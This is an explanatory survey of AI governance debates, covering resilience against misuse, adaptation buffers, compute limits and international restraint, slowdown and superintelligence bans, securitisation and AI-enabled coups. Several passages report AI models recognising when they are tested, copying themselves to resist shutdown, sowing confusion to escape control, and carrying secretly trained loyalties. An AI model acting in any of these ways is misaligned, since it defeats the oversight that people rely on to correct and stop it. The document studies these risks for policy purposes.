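Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two kinds of policy. Nonproliferation limits who can get powerful AI, through export controls on chips, licences for developers or a ban on open weights. Resilience prepares a society to absorb shocks from any source and recover. They favour resilience partly because they doubt that nonproliferation can last. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so a government would have to inspect smaller and smaller computer systems to enforce the limits. They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If only a few companies could build advanced models, one flaw could affect every business that relied on them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

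People who hold this view also don't expect much from training models to refuse harmful requests. A criminal who wants to break into a company may ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Spam filters, browsers that block fake websites and staff who know the trick are better defences. Most of these already exist, because people were writing fraudulent emails long before AI could.

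Much of this programme would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, research on defences and more technical staff in government. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that encouraging open models and competition is a gamble. Both would help defenders and spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology, but they would make a superintelligence harder to control.

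In May 2026 they had to defend their views on safety against a sympathetic critic, the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he accepted their economic forecast but thought that AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation. AI's slow spread through the economy is a poor answer to his concern, because an attacker such as a criminal gang can use a new model on the day it comes out, without having to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator.

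Kapoor and Narayanan agree. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say their case on misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs into software to find one that makes it fail. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. But they became mainly defensive tools, because a company has better access to its own systems than an attacker does and can fix the flaws it finds.

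Earlier transitions were rougher. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might upset the balance again. They are most worried about schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which often can't defend themselves well. Fuzzers helped defenders partly because a software company can send a repair to all its customers, which nobody can do for the human body. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and that a government can intervene at each of these points, for instance by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

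Their position on restriction has softened a little. In 2025 they told policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They now say limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and good testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They still expect restrictions to gain a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up, and they fear that a government relying on restrictions would ask for more power each time the restrictions failed.

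### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the idea of resilience more exact by dividing the path from a model to a disaster into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Controls on AI itself act on the first two steps, while adaptation reduces the damage from the third step onwards, taking as given which AI exists and who has it. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

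Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adaptation:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive.
- Defence makes it less likely that a harmful use succeeds.
- Remedy limits the impact after it has succeeded.

Suppose a group wants to use AI to cut off a city's electricity. Hackers did something like this without AI in December 2015. They used fraudulent emails to get into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, opened circuit breakers remotely, and left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours.

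Avoidance would begin before the group attacks. Bernardi and colleagues suggest better detection of intrusions and international agreements on bringing attackers to justice, both of which make attacking riskier. An electricity company can also publish less about its staff, so that a fraudulent email is harder to write. The threat of prison will be a stronger deterrent to a gang that wants money than to someone working for a hostile government.

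Defence is for the case where the group attacks anyway. The company can use AI to find weaknesses in its network and spot strange logins, and can exchange warnings with other companies. It can also separate its office computers from the ones that operate the breakers, so that attackers don't gain control of the grid if an employee opens a malicious attachment.

Remedy means limiting the harm after an attack has cut the power. Bernardi and colleagues list spare capacity, plans for rapid repair, and compensation. In Ukraine, engineers went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A hospital with a working generator can get through six hours without mains power. But repair is much slower if the attackers destroy equipment, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

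The effects of these measures multiply, like those of the barriers against rare attackers. Halving each of the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success would cut the expected damage to an eighth.

Remedies are worth much less when the initial harm is itself the disaster, because compensation cannot bring back people who have died. An engineered pandemic leaves some room for remedy, because a government can trace cases, hand out masks and develop a vaccine before the virus has spread widely. If the virus spreads too fast for that, the attack has to be prevented, and controls on the models themselves become more attractive. Bernardi and colleagues accept this and present adaptation as a complement to such controls. GovAI's *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, which shares an author with their paper, defends targeted restrictions on capabilities, including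 limits on who may use some models and for what. Adaptation works best against harms that are frequent and limited, because people can learn from each one.

### The adaptation buffer

Restrictions can be worth imposing even if they can't last. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best models cost more to train each year, but any given level of performance gets cheaper to match. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

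A government can therefore find out who is building the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous data centres. But to keep a particular capability from everyone, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it must watch more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

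She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability at the frontier and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what is coming and most attackers don't yet have it. Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can break into the software that runs power grids. A model that anyone can download will be able to do the same in eight months, but grid operators need fourteen months to repair their systems, so they will be exposed for six months. If governments could delay the downloadable model by six months, or if better testing had revealed the danger six months earlier, the operators would finish in time. The capability would still spread eventually, so the extra time would help only if the operators used it to make repairs.

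Toner would use the buffer to help infrastructure companies improve their security and to build the abilities of frontier models into common defensive software. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field. She thinks the buffer has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI has said its models are close to doing so.

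The idea also raises a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the slow procedures that stop a hospital from adopting AI carelessly may also stop it from adopting defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) suggests that people who see AI as normal might expect defensive systems to take a couple of decades to spread, much longer than any likely buffer. Some defences partly avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to change how they work. Google can update a browser on an enormous number of computers within weeks without most users noticing. But an engineer may have to shut down part of a substation to update a controller that has run the same software for twenty years. Adaptation will probably be quicker for phones and email than for power grids, where failure would do more harm.

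Toner thinks her strategy has a poor chance of working if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also doesn't apply it to the danger that AI systems escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the related objection that people who rule out restraint would have no plan if slowing AI down turned out to be the only way for humanity to survive.

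### Whether AI strengthens the state

Governments would have to do a lot to adapt, and Suleyman and Bhaskar expect them to become weaker, but AI could also make them stronger. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that algorithmic tools can give public bodies more reach, more responsive services and better evidence for their decisions. A tax office could compare millions of returns and flag the few an inspector should read. An agency could summarise thousands of comments on a proposed rule in an afternoon, shortening one of the delays behind the pacing problem. A welfare office could explain its rules at any hour to people who would otherwise wait on the telephone. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and benefits, and that governments are far behind in offering this service.

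There is little evidence so far for a stronger state. Engin and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure any gains. They warn that public bodies often lack the knowledge and equipment to use these tools, while companies adopt them readily, so companies may gradually take over the work of governing. Governments can also move too quickly. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Better software wouldn't have helped the tax department that identified fictitious firms and then failed to pursue them. A more capable state also isn't necessarily a balanced one. Engin and colleagues use the term "authoritarian efficiency" for ability without legitimacy.

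Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the same problem in the United States. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have made the federal government bad at providing them. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. They recommend repairing the ordinary process of making policy. That is good advice, but it weakens their forecast that societies will adapt, because they have shown only that societies could adapt if their governments worked better.

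### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as almost a tautology. They say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt it, because they are predicting AI's effects rather than its abilities. Fast adoption in consequential work would be a reason for doubt. If hospitals, courts and power companies handed important decisions to AI within a year or two of its being able to make them, regulators would lose the time to adapt that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to have.

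In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Later evidence challenges the prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

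Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. An August 2026 essay in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, gives early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. A month later, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

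The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI and not while developers are building it, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. They could reply that ordinary security measures would have stopped the attack. But if a leading developer didn't take those measures, a small company might not either.

The best test of whether societies are adapting to misuse is what happens when a buffer ends. Suppose hospitals know for a year that AI can find a certain kind of flaw in their systems, and then a model that anyone can download gains the same ability. If gangs used that model to shut down hospitals in several countries, the cause might be bad luck or one badly run repair programme. If this happened with one capability after another, and the damage grew as models improved, adaptation would be failing even where defenders had fair warning. Waiting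 for such evidence would be too dangerous with engineered pandemics, so governments would have to judge from smaller signs, such as how many DNA companies screen their orders and how quickly factories could produce a new vaccine.

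## The view that governments must act before they lose the means to restrain AI

Toner's buffer helps only if governments notice that it has begun. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, thinks they could unknowingly miss a more important deadline, after which they could no longer stop or slow AI even if they decided to. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), he argues that several trends are taking this ability away, but that governments can keep it with fairly few resources if they start soon. Others who share this worry want governments to slow AI down now, or to ban its most powerful forms.

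### The option to restrain

Barnett defines the option to restrain AI as the ability of major governments to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. A government can keep this option without ever using it.

What could destroy the option depends on what restraint would involve. Barnett assumes a regime that he and three colleagues at MIRI designed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt dangerous advances while people go on using current AI. The regime has four main parts:

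- States ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute".
- They gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory so that they go nowhere else.
- They restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as ways of getting the same ability from less compute.
- They let other states check all this, because no state will hold back for long if it suspects that its rivals are racing ahead.

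The limit applies to training because the use of a trained model is much harder to control. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. To prevent use, inspectors would have to find every small cluster that might hold a copy of the model.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because even a state that destroyed every copy couldn't prove it to a rival. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save versions as they go, so they routinely make many copies. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that it would be far easier never to train a dangerous model.

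He uses "catastrophically dangerous" to describe a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. A system that automated AI research might therefore qualify even if it had never harmed anyone and its users thought of it as a very good programmer.

### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the means to restrain AI, sorted into four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

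| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new chip production becomes too scattered to track | Someone learns to fool the monitors on chips |
| Effectiveness of the training limit | Algorithms keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less compute, or models become dangerous when they run for longer | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; limits on research fail | |
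| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases or steals one; one that can survive without human help gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; AI development spreads to more countries, or the great powers fall out | AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

Even if governments could find 95 per cent of the world's chips, the rest might be enough for one large secret training run. Smuggled chips leave no formal records. Barnett also expects some states to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, or to keep inspectors out of military data centres. He is less worried about new chips, because very few factories can make them.

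Better algorithms would make the training limit less effective each year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today, it would take about 400 after five years at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fast one. Eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough, at which point limits on compute would no longer work.

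A dangerous model would be even harder to restrain if it could copy itself to new servers and resist being switched off. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses to such a system, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

One pathway can also trigger another. Suppose a great power refuses to let foreign inspectors into its research sites. Barnett rates this as reversible, since a later leader could let them in. But without inspections nobody can confirm that rivals have stopped their research, so other states abandon their own limits. Researchers go on making algorithms more efficient, and no government can undo those discoveries. Eventually someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, perhaps on a cluster too small to attract attention, and one leak is enough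 to spread it everywhere, which nobody can reverse. If the model can do AI research, limits on human researchers also become nearly pointless.

Barnett presented the paper in July at a machine-learning conference workshop in Seoul. In it, he maps what depends on what, without giving probabilities or dates. The ratings are his own judgement. Those for released models and published algorithms are hard to dispute because both are easy to copy, but the political ratings are more speculative.

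### Acting without a warning

Barnett also argues that governments will get no reliable warning before it is too late to restrain AI. Nobody knows how widely chips can spread before tracking them becomes hopeless, or how to measure whether a model could start a runaway process of AI research. Developers do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Governments may not recognize the limit until they have passed it, so he advises them to act early.

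This argument rests on irreversibility. A government that restricts AI too soon loses some benefits but can lift the restriction later, whereas one that waits too long may have no way left to restrain AI. Even a modest chance of losing that ability can justify some restrictions that turn out to be premature.

This view is also an attempt to escape Collingridge's dilemma. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay, similarly proposes that governments build the capacity to govern now and leave the rules until later, since institutions take a long time to build. A government can hire inspectors or count chips without knowing what AI will do in 2030.

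Stopping would also take time. *Stop AI now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the American government would have to decide to stop and reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few others, and the rest of the world would have to join in. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating their first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1982 and signed it in 1991.

Barnett's recommendations are mild compared with his fears. He wants governments to find existing stockpiles of chips and require new chips to contain a tamper-resistant device that reports their location. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Export controls would keep chip-making equipment in countries likely to accept inspection. Governments would also fund research on monitors that can distinguish training from use, make developers report dangerous capabilities,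 protect whistleblowers, and exchange information with rivals. They might even station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

His argument seems to require more than this, because training a dangerous model is itself one way to lose the option, and by his account nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first. If so, only stopping fairly soon would keep the option for certain. Better reporting might reveal the danger in time, but that is hard to reconcile with the claim that no sign is reliable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper by its governance team goes further than *The Closing Window*. It compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and accepts only the one in which humanity builds an "off switch" and then probably uses it. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still want the switch as a precaution.

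### Keeping the option, slowing down and banning superintelligence

Barnett's paper calls on governments only to keep the ability to restrain AI. People often confuse this demand with two others, that governments slow AI down now and that they prohibit superintelligence.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) makes the second argument. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) calls the proposal a strong baseline but says governments must agree to it too. Governments would use the time gained to build ways to detect secret development, test for dangerous capabilities and manage incidents together.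 Voluntary pledges would come first, followed by binding rules and an international body to enforce them.

Paul Christiano wants to slow AI development sooner. He co-invented the training method behind ChatGPT, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him as saying that "our brakes are not good enough". He wants development to slow immediately and stay slow until companies and governments have the means to slow it later. He described this as "not training GPT-7", and he isn't asking anyone to give up the models they have.

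Paul Christiano favors slowing down partly because theft could take away a company's option to stop. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model and decides not to use it. If China steals the model, the company can no longer pause without leaving China as the only one using it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

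Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In the lectures, he puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if companies build as quickly and easily as they can. He says such numbers aren't based on a model or a comparable set of past cases, so they are one well-informed person's opinion.

Companies may be unable to slow down AI by themselves. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, gives the example of OpenAI, which paused its largest training run for a few weeks when GPT-6 Astra turned out to be very good at hacking. Outside testers later found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if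 a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

On the other hand, Tom Reed quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who thinks that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. They include the heads of the AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has a plan to slow it down, but even under this plan only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

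The third demand is for a ban on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that no known method would let people control AI systems vastly more capable than themselves. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement. Countries that joined would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any country that broke the ban. He points to an unusual range of supporters, including Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

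In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit the development and use of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. The pause would apply to systems much less powerful than those the bill bans.

A ban on superintelligence might be no narrower in practice than a general slowdown. If developers can't predict what a model will do before they train it, inspectors can't either. They would need a simpler test, such as the amount of compute, with the limit set well below the level that anyone considers dangerous. Barnett says that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same machinery as halting it. The three demands differ mainly in how low governments set the limit and when they start to enforce it.

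### If the danger is smaller than it looks

One objection is that governments would be paying for protection against something that may never happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against treating scenarios as forecasts. For example, evidence that AI can cause serious damage isn't evidence that people would be unable to contain the damage or recover from it, and each of those claims needs a separate argument.

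Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about the odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20 per cent. They agreed that this difference matters less than it might seem, because either number is high enough to require a serious plan. This is a better argument for keeping the option to halt AI development than for halting it immediately. An immediate halt could delay new medicines and might come before the public understands why it is necessary. A government that used up its political support on a premature pause could also find it harder to impose a second one.

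Barnett's less burdensome measures also have drawbacks. If small companies had to rent their computing power, a few cloud providers would gain influence over all of them, a kind of concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor consider fragile. His export controls could also work against the diplomacy he proposes. Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the United States should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty, and few things have antagonised China more than restrictions on chip-making equipment.

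### If a rival cheats

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, questions the common assumption that a country would be foolish to slow down when its rivals might not. In his example, a country believes that the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

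In an illustrative scoring, extinction counts as 0, survival in a world led by one's own country as 1, survival in one led by the rival as 0.5, and survival in a shared one as 0.75. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and rushing is worth only 0.5. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and rushing with an even chance of finishing first is worth 0.35. The best choice is therefore to do whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does.

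On these numbers, holding back remains slightly better even if there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is secretly rushing, so inspections don't have to be perfect. But the result depends on how much a government fears its rival. If it thought a world led by the rival was no better than extinction, and valued a shared world at 0.5, holding back would be worth 0.45 and rushing 0.5. Carlsmith adds that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does.

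Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI through their company Gladstone AI, think a formal treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. They predict in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the American and Chinese leaders will make a deal right after an AI accident kills many people. They also say nobody yet has the technology to verify such a deal with confidence. If they are right, this is a reason to develop the technology beforehand, as Barnett recommends, because a deal made in an emergency would have to rely on existing tools.

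The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows why verification matters. It banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades.

### If inspectors need to see everything

Great powers are reluctant to let foreigners into secret facilities, but Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under START despite their deep distrust. He concedes that today's leaders probably wouldn't accept the equivalent for AI, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

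START shows that enemies can agree to inspections, but its inspectors had an easier job because they mostly counted missiles, bombers and warheads at declared sites. AI inspectors would have to know what chips were doing, since identical racks could be used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Barnett suggests satellite images, electricity use and sales records as less intrusive checks for hidden data centres. If states didn't trust the monitors inside a data centre, they could switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power was off. That would be convincing, but it would also prevent the ordinary uses of AI that the regime is supposed to protect.

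### If governments abuse the controls

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", but his main worry about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power and put AI development in fewer hands. He also fears that democracies might give up ground to authoritarian rivals. *The Closing Window* says little about who would oversee the supervisors, even though the regime would give governments control over most of the world's advanced computing.

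One argument for early restraint is that it affects relatively few people, because inspectors can leave private computers alone as long as training takes enormous data centres. Christiano adds that an AI system trying to escape control could sow confusion during a shutdown, leaving ordinary people unable to tell whether the AI, the government or a company was to blame. They would have more reason to believe the government if it was following rules they had already seen.

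But a compute limit stays narrow only while the restrictions on research hold. Barnett's suggestions for what to do if they fail include lowering the permitted size of private clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, and giving the search to intelligence agencies. Enforcing the restrictions would also be intrusive, because one of his methods is to track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Where courts are independent, a scientist could challenge an official who abused those interviews, but elsewhere the government would have a list of its most capable computer scientists and a legal reason to question them.

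## The view that state power is the greater danger

Some people worry more about state power than about the misuse it would prevent. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI to weaken the state, but Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Locked Down* (2026) that the American government will take control of frontier AI whatever anyone says, and that it has good reasons to do so. He fears that it will end up with more power than a free society can safely allow.

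### How a lockdown could happen

Leicht is writing about securitisation, in which decisions about a technology move from civilian and commercial bodies to national security ones. In another essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he treats securitisation as a matter of degree, with the Manhattan Project at one end, energy production in the middle and the internet at the other.

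The process starts with reasonable questions from officials. They ask whether anyone could train the safeguards out of a model if a company publishes its weights. They also ask whether somebody will find a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to ignore its safeguards, if the company sells access to everyone who pays. The company can honestly answer only that there probably won't be many jailbreaks, or that an attack would take time. That may be good enough for an ordinary product, but an intelligence official worries about the attempts that succeed. If one attempt in a thousand gets past a safeguard, about ten in ten thousand will work.

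No law gives officials general authority over new models, so they begin by telling developers they would like a say in decisions that affect security. Developers agree, partly because they fear what the government might do if they refused and partly because their own products alarm them. Before releasing Fable 5, for example, Anthropic negotiated with officials over several rounds to show that its filters would block dangerous requests. Leicht doesn't think anyone involved is malicious. Officials often reverse half of the measures they adopted in a hurry, but some usually remain.

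Access then narrows to partners the government trusts. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an American executive order of June 2026 lets the government preview certain models before any other trusted partner, and the threshold for which models count is classified. The preview is nominally voluntary. A bank with early access could repair its systems months before a smaller rival that the government had excluded. Companies can also abuse the power to choose who gets access. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* objects that, whatever Anthropic's motives for withholding Mythos's capabilities, nobody has settled who should make such decisions.

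In the last step, the government uses advanced AI to stop others from catching up. Barnett assumes that better algorithms will eventually make any limit on training ineffective. Leicht thinks a government with the best models could prevent this by watching for developers who are close behind, monitoring how people make and use advanced chips, and speeding up its own research to widen its lead. If Leicht is right, a lockdown could last indefinitely.

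### Why AI is easier to seize than printing

Printing spread through the Holy Roman Empire because no authority there was strong enough to stop it. Modern states are much stronger, and Leicht thinks they have failed to restrict a technology only when it was unusually hard to control. His main example is encryption. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but encryption is mathematics that any home computer can run. Supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, which people abroad could scan and run.

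Frontier AI needs huge data centres and huge investment, both of which a government can disrupt. Leicht adds that the government and AI companies increasingly depend on each other. The government wants the companies' technology and the stock-market gains they bring, while the companies will accept a lot of control to stay competitive. The owner of an AI system can also use it to police other people's use of AI, whereas the owner of a printing press could not use it to stop others from printing.

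This applies better to training new models than to using finished ones. The US government can seize a data centre in Texas but not one in China, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Leicht himself expects that models with today's dangerous abilities will run on ordinary computers unless somebody intervenes. His claim that a lockdown could be stable therefore depends on whether a lead in AI would let one government control developers in other countries, which no government has yet shown it can do.

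### Dividing the authority

Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks securitisation will happen anyway, so he wants to divide the resulting power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and third parties. For example, a civilian agency might test models using threat information from an intelligence agency. A statute would limit how long either agency could block a release, and outside auditors would check both.

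Congress would have to pass that statute. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), Leicht says he wouldn't be surprised if lawmakers kept fairly quiet about AI until after the midterm elections. He expects them to decide in 2027 that they can't face another election having done nothing.

The hardest case for anyone who fears state power is a capability that lets a few people kill many. For example, a company might discover that its model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. Leicht's approach handles this case fairly well because he accepts that governments will restrict such a model. An agency could block the model for a month on its own authority, but would then need approval from a court or a congressional committee to continue.

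A larger problem is that a bad enough attack could frighten every branch of government at once. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and only one senator voted against it. Divided authority works best if legislators set its limits before an emergency.

### Rulers who need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove a check on rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the country, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to do it, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people. *Extreme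 power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point about officials who can "slow-walk" an order, and adds that a runaway lead in AI research would give whoever had it still more power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways AI could make a coup easier:

- AI systems that replace soldiers or officials may be loyal to one leader, where the people they replaced had some loyalty to the law.
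- Someone may secretly train a model to serve them, and the hidden loyalty may persist after an army or a ministry starts using it.
- A small group may have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The plotters could be the heads of an AI company as easily as a president or a general, so taking power away from the state wouldn't remove the danger.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to set rules against helping with coups and make their models follow them, which would partly restore the soldier's power to refuse. They also want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent institutions. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a president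 who had corrupted one supplier's model would not control the drones or communications systems that ran on another's.

Some libertarians rely even more on technical limits. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues that regulation can't keep up with AI and that developers should train their models to respect liberty. It cites a recommendation from Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), to use systems that have no central person for a government to threaten. But anyone who controls a model's weights can retrain it to ignore liberty, so a rule against helping with coups is safe only if the ruler can't retrain the model without other people's help. A supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wouldn't rule out using its models for domestic mass surveillance, but the government may find another supplier.

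Good historical evidence supports the claim that rulers depend on cooperation, but the rest of the argument is a forecast, because AI can't yet replace a police force. The safeguards also conflict somewhat with protection against lone attackers. Wider access to powerful AI makes a coup harder, but mass murder becomes easier if the public can use a model that designs viruses. Davidson and his colleagues avoid most of this conflict by proposing access for several institutions rather than for everyone. A rival company, a vaccine laboratory and a legislature's auditors could all examine such a model, though each extra copy would give thieves another target.

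### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes reducing the need for control by making defence easier. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". People would speed up technologies that protect more than they harm and that don't give a central authority more power. He thinks liberty does best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, in his view, people either suffer a catastrophe or submit to a protector who never gives up power.

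He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it. Instructions are available within weeks for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make. About 60 per cent of people voluntarily put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out in two months.

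The arithmetic is plausible for many viruses. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people are then careful enough to infect nobody, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak shrinks. For a virus as contagious as measles, with about 15 infections per case, the same measures would leave an average of 3, and the outbreak would keep growing.

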